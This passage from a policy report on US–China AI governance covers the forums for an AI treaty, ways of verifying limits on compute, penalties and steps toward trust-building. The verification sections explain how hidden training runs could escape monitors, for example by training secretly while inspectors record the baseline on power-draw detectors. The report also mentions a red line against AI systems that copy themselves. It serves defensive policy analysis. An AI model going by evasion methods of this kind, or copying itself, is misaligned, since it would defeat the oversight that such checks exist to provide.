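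*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text weakened during the week. Early in the week, a clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, delegates tried "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define. That night, the majority accepted "instrument" instead of "protocol", which left open whether the result would be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three on Saturday morning, both had been removed, and the members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

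A group of government experts now has 2027 and 2028 to write the text on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members will decide only after that whether to make it binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia had said the existing laws of war were enough.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold's gloomier view seems closer to the truth, because Russia and the United States will have the same veto in 2028. Still, the experts now have a text to write, which is some progress after 12 years of discussion.

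The American position in Geneva fits poorly with Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Two days after that summit, American diplomats helped block negotiations on a binding rule. The administration seems to prefer a loose understanding between two presidents to a treaty among 128 governments. China has been less openly opposed to such a rule. In 2018 it said it favored a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines these weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify.

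Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. They did this with landmines in the 1990s, when Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside the consensus talks, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. The treaty did much to make mines unacceptable, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never given up its own mines. An AI treaty without the United States and China would be weaker still, because it would not cover the developers that most need to be restrained.

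### China's new organization

China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in which the United States has no vote. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

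By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement establishing it, as 曹 and 孙 reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so one more after Russia's would be enough.

WAICO has modest powers. Magliveras, who went through the agreement article by article, notes that it covers only civilian AI. The organization is supposed to help members build AI skills, match countries that need technology with suppliers, and align rules and technical standards. None of its functions is to limit or inspect anyone's models.

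A council of all members decides by consensus if possible. Otherwise, a decision needs two thirds of those present and voting, and two thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 founders ratified, at least 26 would have to attend, and if exactly 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes would be enough. China gave itself no veto, but it has little need for one because the organization cannot restrain its laboratories. Magliveras worries more about the early period, when there may be only three members and two could hold a valid meeting. The council may accept money from companies and individuals, so Chinese AI developers could help fund the organization.

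Any state may apply to join WAICO, and its council may admit non-members as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The United States could therefore observe without joining. But it would be very unlikely to negotiate limits on American companies there, because China proposed the organization, hosts it and has the strongest AI industry of any member.

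Tanner and colleagues summarized a July discussion in which experts saw WAICO as largely for show, without clear commitments. This view may underrate its appeal to members, many of which want affordable technology more than commitments. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that the AI race is leaving behind.

### European and British initiatives

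The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it as soon as it opened for signature on 5 September 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*. Parties to the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty excludes national defense and lets each government choose how to apply the principles to private companies.

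The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Magliveras found that no party had ratified it by August 2026, almost two years after the signing. Like-minded governments can evidently agree on a text and then lose interest in it. China took no part in the negotiations, and the convention sets no limits on what frontier models can do, so it is a poor starting point for a US–China agreement.

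Finland and Norway led a call for binding safety measures in September 2026, but neither the United States nor China supported it. The call's sponsors could start work on a treaty among themselves, as the opponents of landmines did, but they have few frontier AI developers for it to restrain.

Britain has a better chance of getting both powers to negotiate, because it will lead the G20 in 2027 and both are members. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

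G20 leaders work by consensus and their declarations do not bind anyone, so the compact would probably be a political declaration. In November 2023 Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign one, the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. American attitudes have changed since then. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China could still both sign a sentence about keeping humans in control, because both presidents already say this. Independent checks on American laboratories would be much harder to agree on.

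### What other governments want

Many governments want help with AI before they want limits on it. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning the training, computers and institutions that countries need to use AI well. Most of the other groups, which included companies and researchers, put safety first.

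Poorer countries also worry about the dangers. Liberia's ambassador warned during the UN's September meetings that hesitation could lead to catastrophe. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, Guterres said that countries differ greatly in their ability to manage the risks, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He wanted governments to be able to test whether a system works safely in their own languages and conditions, and has proposed a global fund to help them. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may not refuse them in Swahili, so the fund would pay for safety as well as development.

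Poorer countries also have reason to fear a treaty that the two powers write alone. It could deny them chips or open models in the name of safety while American and Chinese companies kept the strongest systems. Guterres told the founders of WAICO that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a seat may not give them much influence. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reported.

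Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have more to bargain with. Some make parts of the chip supply chain, and several have institutes that can test frontier models. Their main worry is dependence on American AI. After the June cutoff of Anthropic's models, many members of Pax Silica, the US-led technology partnership, wanted assurances that they could keep using American models. Middle powers would want any treaty to guarantee that access and give them a vote on changes to rules that their own companies must follow.

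| Forum | Members | Could its rules bind? | Speed so far | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly and Global Dialogue | 193 | No | 22 months from the compact to the first dialogue | Takes part but rejects global governance | Wants the UN as the main forum |
| Security Council | 15, five with a veto | Yes, on every UN member | Weeks, if all five permanent members accept | Opposes new controls | Criticizes technology blocs |
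| WAICO | 38 founding members | Perhaps, on members | One year from proposal to signing | Outside | Founder and host |
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly European and allied states | Yes, after five ratifications | No ratifications two years after signing | Signed in 2024 | Outside |
| G20 and the Manchester Compact | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Planned for 2027 | Member | Member |
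| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 | Yes, on states that accept a protocol | 12 years of talks on autonomous weapons | Prefers voluntary norms | Favors a narrow ban |
| US–China dialogue | 2 | Yes, if they write a treaty | 28 months between the first two AI sessions | Takes part | Takes part |

### Start with two or start with everyone

The strongest argument for starting with only the United States and China is that together they could restrain nearly all frontier AI development. By the UN panel's figures, they have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. They would need a few others early on, chiefly Taiwan and the Netherlands for chips and chip-making machines, but they wouldn't need all 193 UN members.

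A treaty negotiated by a few countries can also gain members later. In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks, after years of unsuccessful talks. They opened it to all states, and more than 100 others joined. France and China refused and kept testing bombs in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. An AI agreement would face a similar danger if a country stayed outside it and invited developers to move there. That country would need many advanced chips, which the two powers and their suppliers could withhold.

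A deal between just the two powers can still be slow to negotiate, as the long gap after the 2024 Geneva talks shows. It would also have little legitimacy in other countries. Governments that had no part in writing the rules would be slow to pass laws against the AI training it forbids or to report suspicious data centers. They might also suspect that the two powers were protecting their lead.

A universal treaty would answer that complaint and could offer poorer countries money and technology in return for joining. But under consensus, Russia or any other state could block it. Under majority voting, the United States could stay out, and China would then have little reason to accept limits. A universal treaty would also take years to negotiate, and AI may develop too quickly for that. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE told Stokel-Walker that even getting a treaty before the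 next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, would be "difficult", which understates the difficulty.

Talks between the two powers could be combined with a wider negotiation, as they were for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave a disarmament committee in Geneva identical drafts, which they had worked out between themselves. Other governments on the committee then won important changes, including the duty to negotiate disarmament and stronger rights to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty was ready to sign in July 1968, less than a year after the drafts appeared.

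Washington and Beijing could first agree on limits for their own AI laboratories, since nobody else can make them accept any. They could then let other governments negotiate the parts on access to models, help with testing and the rules for new members. The two powers would have to be sincere about this. The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament came without a deadline, and governments that remember this will probably ask for guaranteed amounts of computing power and money by set dates.

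## How compliance could be checked and violations answered

Neither the United States nor China would limit its AI laboratories for long without evidence that the other was doing the same. No single check could provide that evidence. A satellite can find a large data center, for example, but cannot show what its chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer's declarations are accurate, that the declared work is allowed, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centers. A cheat would need to get past only one of these checks, so the system's reliability depends largely on the weakest one.

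### Declaring chips and data centers

Each government would begin by listing its AI data centers, the chips in each one and their owners. Inspectors would visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras so that nobody could move chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could have the list and the chip checks working in less than a year, because neither needs new technology.

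New chips are the easiest to track, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data center. China makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC's in Taiwan.

Chips already in use are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. They expect further research to find the owners of many of the rest but leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten data centers of 100,000 chips each. Some of China's chips arrived despite American export controls, so an amnesty for past smuggling would probably make China's first declaration more honest.

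Chips could eventually report their own location. Servers in several cities would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take two to four years to develop. The difficulty is protecting the secret key that identifies the chip, since anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

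### Finding hidden sites from outside

Outsiders' chances of finding an undeclared site depend mostly on its size. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 chip draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would need about 160 megawatts, as much as 130,000 American homes. Sixteen chips, the most that the 2025 draft treaties let anyone keep unregistered, would need about 26 kilowatts. A lower estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip gives 140 megawatts and 22 kilowatts. The small cluster uses more electricity than most American businesses, but about 943,000 American commercial buildings average at least as much.

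Satellite images can reveal large data centers. In a test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, image-recognition software identified every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that size. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips usually has cooling towers, which look out of place next to such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images than the public does. But the test assumed that nobody was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could conceal sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried.

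Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites, because AI chips run day and night while most businesses close at night. Parshall gives an example from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 AI chips. The utility compared the power entering local lines with the amount customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

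A careful cheat would hide the chips in a factory or hospital that already uses a lot of power. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 chips this way, and calculates how many random inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one secret cluster within two years. The last row of the table extends that method to the training ceiling in the 2025 drafts.

| Secret training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections per year |
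|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 or 3 | More than 70,000 |

American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. Random inspections could therefore catch a very large secret run, but not one that barely exceeded the drafts' ceiling. The figures also assume that inspectors recognize every hidden cluster they visit and that nobody has falsified the electricity data. State-owned companies run China's grid, so American inspectors would rely on records from the government they were checking. Sites with their own generators would not appear in those records.

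A hidden data center leaves other traces. Someone has to buy transformers and cooling equipment and send technicians to replace broken parts. Intelligence agencies can look for such purchases without the other government's permission. They have often helped nuclear inspectors in this way. In 2009, for example, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant near Qom.

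Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight verification proposals and found that most focus more on monitoring known data centers than on finding hidden ones. They think finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors inside a declared data center would still have to find out whether its chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", which resembles an audit of a company's books. The operator would log what every chip did, and inspectors would confirm enough of the log to show that the remaining chip time was too little for a violation.

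Such an audit has to be very accurate in a large data center. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95 percent of a month's work. The remaining 5 percent amounts to 360,000 hours of chip time, enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. After two months, the unexplained time would be enough to exceed the 10^24 FLOP ceiling.

Inspectors could check the log by repeating parts of the training it records. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would pick one at random, repeat the next stretch of training on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would take one to five years to develop.

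Engineers are now testing tools for checking compliance. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system with a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The paper was published after AI company employees called in July 2026 for tools to pace the technology. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Lucid's results will probably be the better guide to whether these tools can withstand someone determined to cheat, because Amodo is describing work that it sells.

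A cruder method would limit the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange large amounts of data, but they need to exchange very little to answer a question in text. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but would be very inefficient for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could set this up within a year, using existing equipment and without seeing any code. But the limits might block legitimate work with images and video, and they would become less useful as developers learned to train models over slow connections.

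Inspectors could also measure the electric current each chip draws. Earlier detectors were trained on examples of known cheating, and some did badly against disguises that weren't in those examples. Scher and Thiergart proposed recording how a chip behaves during permitted work and raising an alarm when its behavior changes. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 chip. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

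The result is promising, but a real data center would be much harder to monitor. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The trial also used a very small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the initial recording of "normal" behavior, the monitor can accept training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors can reduce this risk by running known training later and checking that the alarm goes off, though Kimpson found that this test can miss some kinds of tampering.

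### Inspection without giving away secrets

Inspectors who look more closely could steal more secrets. The most sensitive are model weights and training code. The location of a data center is less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Arms control has dealt with this conflict before by limiting what inspectors could see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors at the gate of a plant in Utah. They checked what came out without learning how the factories worked.

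For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest a small data center that the two sides guard together. The inspecting country would supply and protect the computers, so it could trust their results. The inspected country would control the building around them and prevent anything from leaving except a short answer, such as "complies" or "does not comply". Its models could then be tested there without the inspectors seeing the weights. AI systems might do some of the testing because, unlike human inspectors, they can have their memory erased afterwards.

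Some chips already have a security feature, Confidential Computing, that is meant to let two parties run a test without showing each other their data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. But researchers keep finding ways to break such protections. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of this technology. A government would put far more effort into breaking the protections than most criminals could.

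*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data center as hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. Any change to the data changes its hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes and could later ask for the data behind a random selection of them to be tested in a secure facility. With 3,200 random checks, they would have about a 96 percent chance of catching a developer who had falsified one record in a thousand.

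Simple optical splitters would let both sides watch the same signals, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. The device would make it harder to send the results of secret work out of the data center over the network, but it would not detect the work itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk.

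Governments that need an agreement quickly can give inspectors more access instead of relying on technology. Scher and Thiergart note that an inspector who can read all the code does not need most of these devices. A government that wants to keep its code secret should therefore fund the technology well before the technology is needed. Research funding has been tiny compared with the industry. Baker and colleagues cite grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading type of device, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware checks more broadly.

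### People who report violations

Employees could reveal a violation that sensors had missed. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google DeepMind for Gemini. Even a much smaller secret project would need engineers, electricians and managers who might talk.

A treaty could make it safer for employees to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see the parts of their employer's declaration that cover work they know about, and having inspectors meet staff in person at regular intervals. If everyone has a meeting, nobody can tell from the schedule who reported something. Inspectors could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that, in an AI project run by the US government, someone else represent a worried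 employee in any dispute, so that the employee can stay anonymous while managers resolve the complaint.

Both governments would have to exempt reports of violations from their secrecy laws. Otherwise an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret training run could go to prison as a spy. The exemption could cover only facts that show a violation. Many Chinese employees would still doubt that it protected them.

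The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 200 people has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent. As AI takes over more of the research, projects will need fewer people and will be easier to keep secret.

### What six layers of checks add up to

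Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Needs years of development | Skilled attackers can break them, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Designs and pilots | The most thorough versions require redesigned hardware |
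| Sensors outside chips | Inspectors measure power use and repeat parts of the work | Early trials | Imprecise, and they need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Could start now | Staff may be few, loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Could start now | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties | Governments may be unable to show others their evidence |

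The verification layers that depend on people could start first. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could defeat the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Fixing the chips themselves could be very expensive. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

Several mediocre checks can work well together if they fail for different reasons. If each of six checks misses half of all violations and their failures are independent, the chance that all six miss a given violation is about 1.6 percent.

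Checks that share a weakness together miss many more violations than independent checks do. Suppose one violation in five takes place at a secret military site that none of the six checks can reach, and each check independently misses 37.5 percent of the rest. Each check still misses half of all violations, but the six together miss about 20 percent, nearly 13 times as many as if all their misses were independent. If all six always missed the same violations, they would miss half, no better than one check alone. Adding a method that could reach the military site would therefore help more than adding a seventh sensor in a declared data center.

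More checks also mean more false accusations. If each of the six checks flags an innocent country 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one will flag it in about 26 percent of inspections. Inspectors would need a way to settle these cases before the two governments began punishing each other.

### What nobody can check yet

Inspectors have no good way to find out whether someone has invented a better training method. An algorithm can fit in a short document or in a researcher's memory, and work on it may need only a modest number of chips. Governments could track where the leading researchers work, but that would reveal little about their ideas.

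Stolen weights are also very hard to trace. The weights of even a very large model fit on an ordinary hard disk, and a thief can copy them without damaging the original. Strong security at the data center can make theft harder, but once a copy has left, inspectors would probably discover it only if someone used it on a large scale or talked about it.

Small training runs can go undetected because they fall within most sensors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because checking smaller ones would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and perhaps home computers. But the 2025 drafts restrict much smaller projects than these.

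Secret military and intelligence programs would be the hardest to check. They can combine guarded sites, carefully chosen staff and power supplies that outsiders cannot measure. A government might also use a permitted model for a forbidden purpose without training it in any unusual way. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, gives a fairly optimistic assessment of data centers and concludes that governments could verify many agreements with equipment that already exists or that they could build within a few years. It predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Armed forces can change a drone's software overnight, and few would let a rival read it.

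### Penalties for cheating

Detection deters a government from cheating only if a penalty follows. In the standard model that Parshall uses, a government cheats when its chance of being caught is less than its gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the gain from a secret AI model equals the penalty, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be at least 90 percent. Ordinary penalties might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance. The other side would then have to find the project early enough to stop it.

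The first evidence would usually be ambiguous, such as a sensor alarm or an unexplained use of power. Baker and colleagues propose that the accusing side first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer inspection or a temporary shutdown, and finally impose partial penalties. A company might also have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. If the treaty required governments to report violations by their own companies, a government that stayed silent would give others reason to treat it as an accomplice.

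These steps take time, while a data center with 100,000 chips could pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in seven hours. Inspectors could cut the power to a declared site much faster than diplomats could meet. But neither government would let the other's inspectors hold a switch that could shut down its AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. That would prevent abuse, but if the accused government were one of those parties, it could block action against itself.

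Losing access to new chips would hurt most countries badly, because so few companies can make them. The threat would be weaker against China, since the United States already withholds its best chips and could not take back any that it sold. Manufacturers could design chips that stop working unless their digital license is renewed every few weeks. But China would have to accept that a rival could disable its data centers, and it would probably insist on sharing control of the licenses.

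The United States and China could each respond to a violation with economic sanctions. The United States can restrict access to dollars and to its market. China can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics, and it refines around 90 percent of the world's supply. Both governments have already used such measures in trade disputes, so each knows that the other can retaliate. Neither could expect the UN Security Council to order sanctions against the other, because both have a veto.

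The most believable penalty is for the other side to stop complying, which it can do without anyone's permission. This would deter a government that valued its rival's restraint more than the head start it could gain by cheating in secret. But the penalty can come late. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. A five-year delay in an AI agreement would give the cheat time to build several generations of models.

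### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government could also threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each side could sabotage the other's attempt to gain a decisive lead, for instance by hacking its data centers, neither would have much reason to try. The paper presents MAIM as a description of deterrence that may soon exist, not a recommendation to attack, and suggests ways to keep it stable.

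The idea is appealing for enforcement because it does not depend on trust or on a vote in an international body, and because a party that cheated would risk losing what it hoped to gain by cheating.

But deterrence works only under demanding conditions, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises doubts about whether they can be met for AI. Both sides need to know which activities would provoke an attack and be able to detect them. The attacker must have the means and the will to act. The threatened damage must be large enough to influence the rival, and the rival must weigh it as expected. Governments may develop the means too slowly or find that sabotage works only once, and their leaders may decide not to attack when the time comes.

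Past attacks partly support these doubts. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its secret nuclear work. An AI developer could keep copies of its weights in several places and resume training from the latest copy. Destroying the developer's data centers would delay it longer, but bombing one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a war between nuclear powers.

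The most dangerous problem is uncertainty about when to attack. No signal as clear as a missile launch shows that a training run is about to produce a decisive advantage. A nervous government might attack too early, or mistake an ordinary malfunction for sabotage and retaliate. To be ready to attack, each side would also want hidden access to the other's networks, which a treaty on cyber capabilities should try to prevent.

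A treaty could make the threat of sabotage less dangerous by stating which training runs are forbidden and letting inspectors settle suspicions before anyone acted on them. Sabotage would then be a last resort against a clear violation. MAIM seems much riskier without a treaty, because each government would have to guess what the other was building and how it would respond.

### Benefits that keep members in

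Members have more reason to comply if they would lose something they use every day by leaving. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and suppliers learned to use that help as leverage. In January 1976 South Korea abandoned its plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs, after the United States had threatened, among other things, to withhold support for South Korea's nuclear power stations.

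The bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty weakened when suppliers made exceptions. India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974, and the main exporters responded by forming a group to coordinate their controls. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against selling to countries without full inspections, although India had never joined the treaty. Members that had given up nuclear weapons then had reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

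An AI treaty could offer its members chips, computing time and online access to frontier models. It would have to specify who could cut a member off and for what reasons, so that no member lost these benefits over an unrelated trade dispute.

Inspectors could also check suppliers, because a company might promise members its best model and quietly give them a weaker one. Baker and colleagues point out that the methods for confirming which model a data center is running could also show members whether they were getting the promised model. Few suppliers would welcome such checks, but they would give countries without frontier developers a direct interest in verification.

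The United States and China would each benefit from an agreement mainly through the other's restraint. Access to American chips would give China another reason to stay in it, as long as Chinese chips remained worse.

### States that stay out

A country outside the agreement would matter only if it owned many advanced chips or helped make them. Most countries do neither, so members could leave them alone and offer them the benefits of joining. Baker and colleagues suggest that members could use export controls and energy policy to keep hardware concentrated in cooperative states, so that outsiders don't become havens for AI companies. Members would also have to stop outsiders from renting members' data centers over the internet. The United States has only recently begun to close this gap in its own export rules.

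Denying all chips to non-member countries would be unfair to harmless users such as hospitals, and unwise because it would encourage smuggling and new suppliers. Members could let outsiders rent computing time in monitored data centers, or buy chips on condition that they allow inspections. Members could reserve sanctions for a country that was building a forbidden model, and would have to agree in advance on what evidence would justify sanctions.

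Inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped recognizing Taiwan's government in 1971, yet it still inspects the island's nuclear material under earlier agreements that involve the United States. China has tolerated that arrangement for decades, and a similar one could cover the chip factories.

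## In what order to proceed, and what would have to change

Nobody could write a treaty with inspectors, penalties and an arrangement for Taiwan all at once, so people who want an agreement disagree mainly about what should come first. Some would begin with modest technical talks or joint research. Others would draft a treaty now and keep it ready for a crisis. Still others would have Trump and Xi make a deal as soon as possible.

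### Start small and don't bargain

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that government specialists from the two countries meet regularly and show each other how they test and control AI models.

The United States and China would start with a short list of dangers that engineers can work on. These include models that help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors such as faulty code that could cripple a power grid. They would compare their tests and safeguards, and each would act on what it learned without waiting for the other. Once some trust had returned, they might discuss red lines and limits on releasing models. Export controls, China's support for open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

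MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to aim for a treaty, or even for shared norms, so their plan is only a first step for anyone who wants a treaty.

Their main evidence is the Lima principle on nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already wanted humans to control nuclear launches, so the presidents only had to negotiate when and how to say so. Parallel action has also worked for cutting weapons. On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. A treaty would have taken years, but neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later accused Russia of not completing its share.

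MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on mismatched delegations, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political officials who turned the discussion to trade. Better-matched teams might have helped a little, but Chinese engineers would probably have had the same instructions to complain about chip controls. In 2026 the delegations are closer in rank, but trade negotiators lead both, which is not the kind of matching MacCarthy and Schonander meant.

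The plan could fail even if the meetings went well, because the specialists could spend years learning a great deal about each other's tests while the models remained unrestricted. Some exchanges would also be risky, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon also helps developers improve that ability.

### Build trust through research

Researchers from the two countries kept working together while their governments were barely talking. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, proposes to build on that work. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has produced a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, included five meetings between October 2023 and early 2026. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, scientists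 from both countries agreed on five red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human help.

Li thinks this cooperation survived because private foundations paid for much of it and because both countries face the same technical risks. The weak point is getting the results to officials. In Washington, the researchers who attend these dialogues mostly have little contact with the people who advise Congress on AI. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, but that makes it hard for foreign colleagues to know whether the opinions they hear are independent.

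As next steps, Li proposes connecting the dialogues with each country's standards body, hiring some participants into government, and having others brief policymakers regularly. The United States and China could also help third countries learn to govern AI, with a neutral host such as Singapore.

Joint research can give negotiators a common technical language, but it can't make them want the same thing, as the Cold War talks on banning nuclear tests showed. In the summer of 1958, Soviet and Western scientists spent seven weeks in Geneva designing a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land to detect tests. Their report made formal negotiations possible that autumn. A few months later the Americans presented new data suggesting that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the Soviet side suspected a trick. The test ban came five years after the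 report and didn't cover underground tests.

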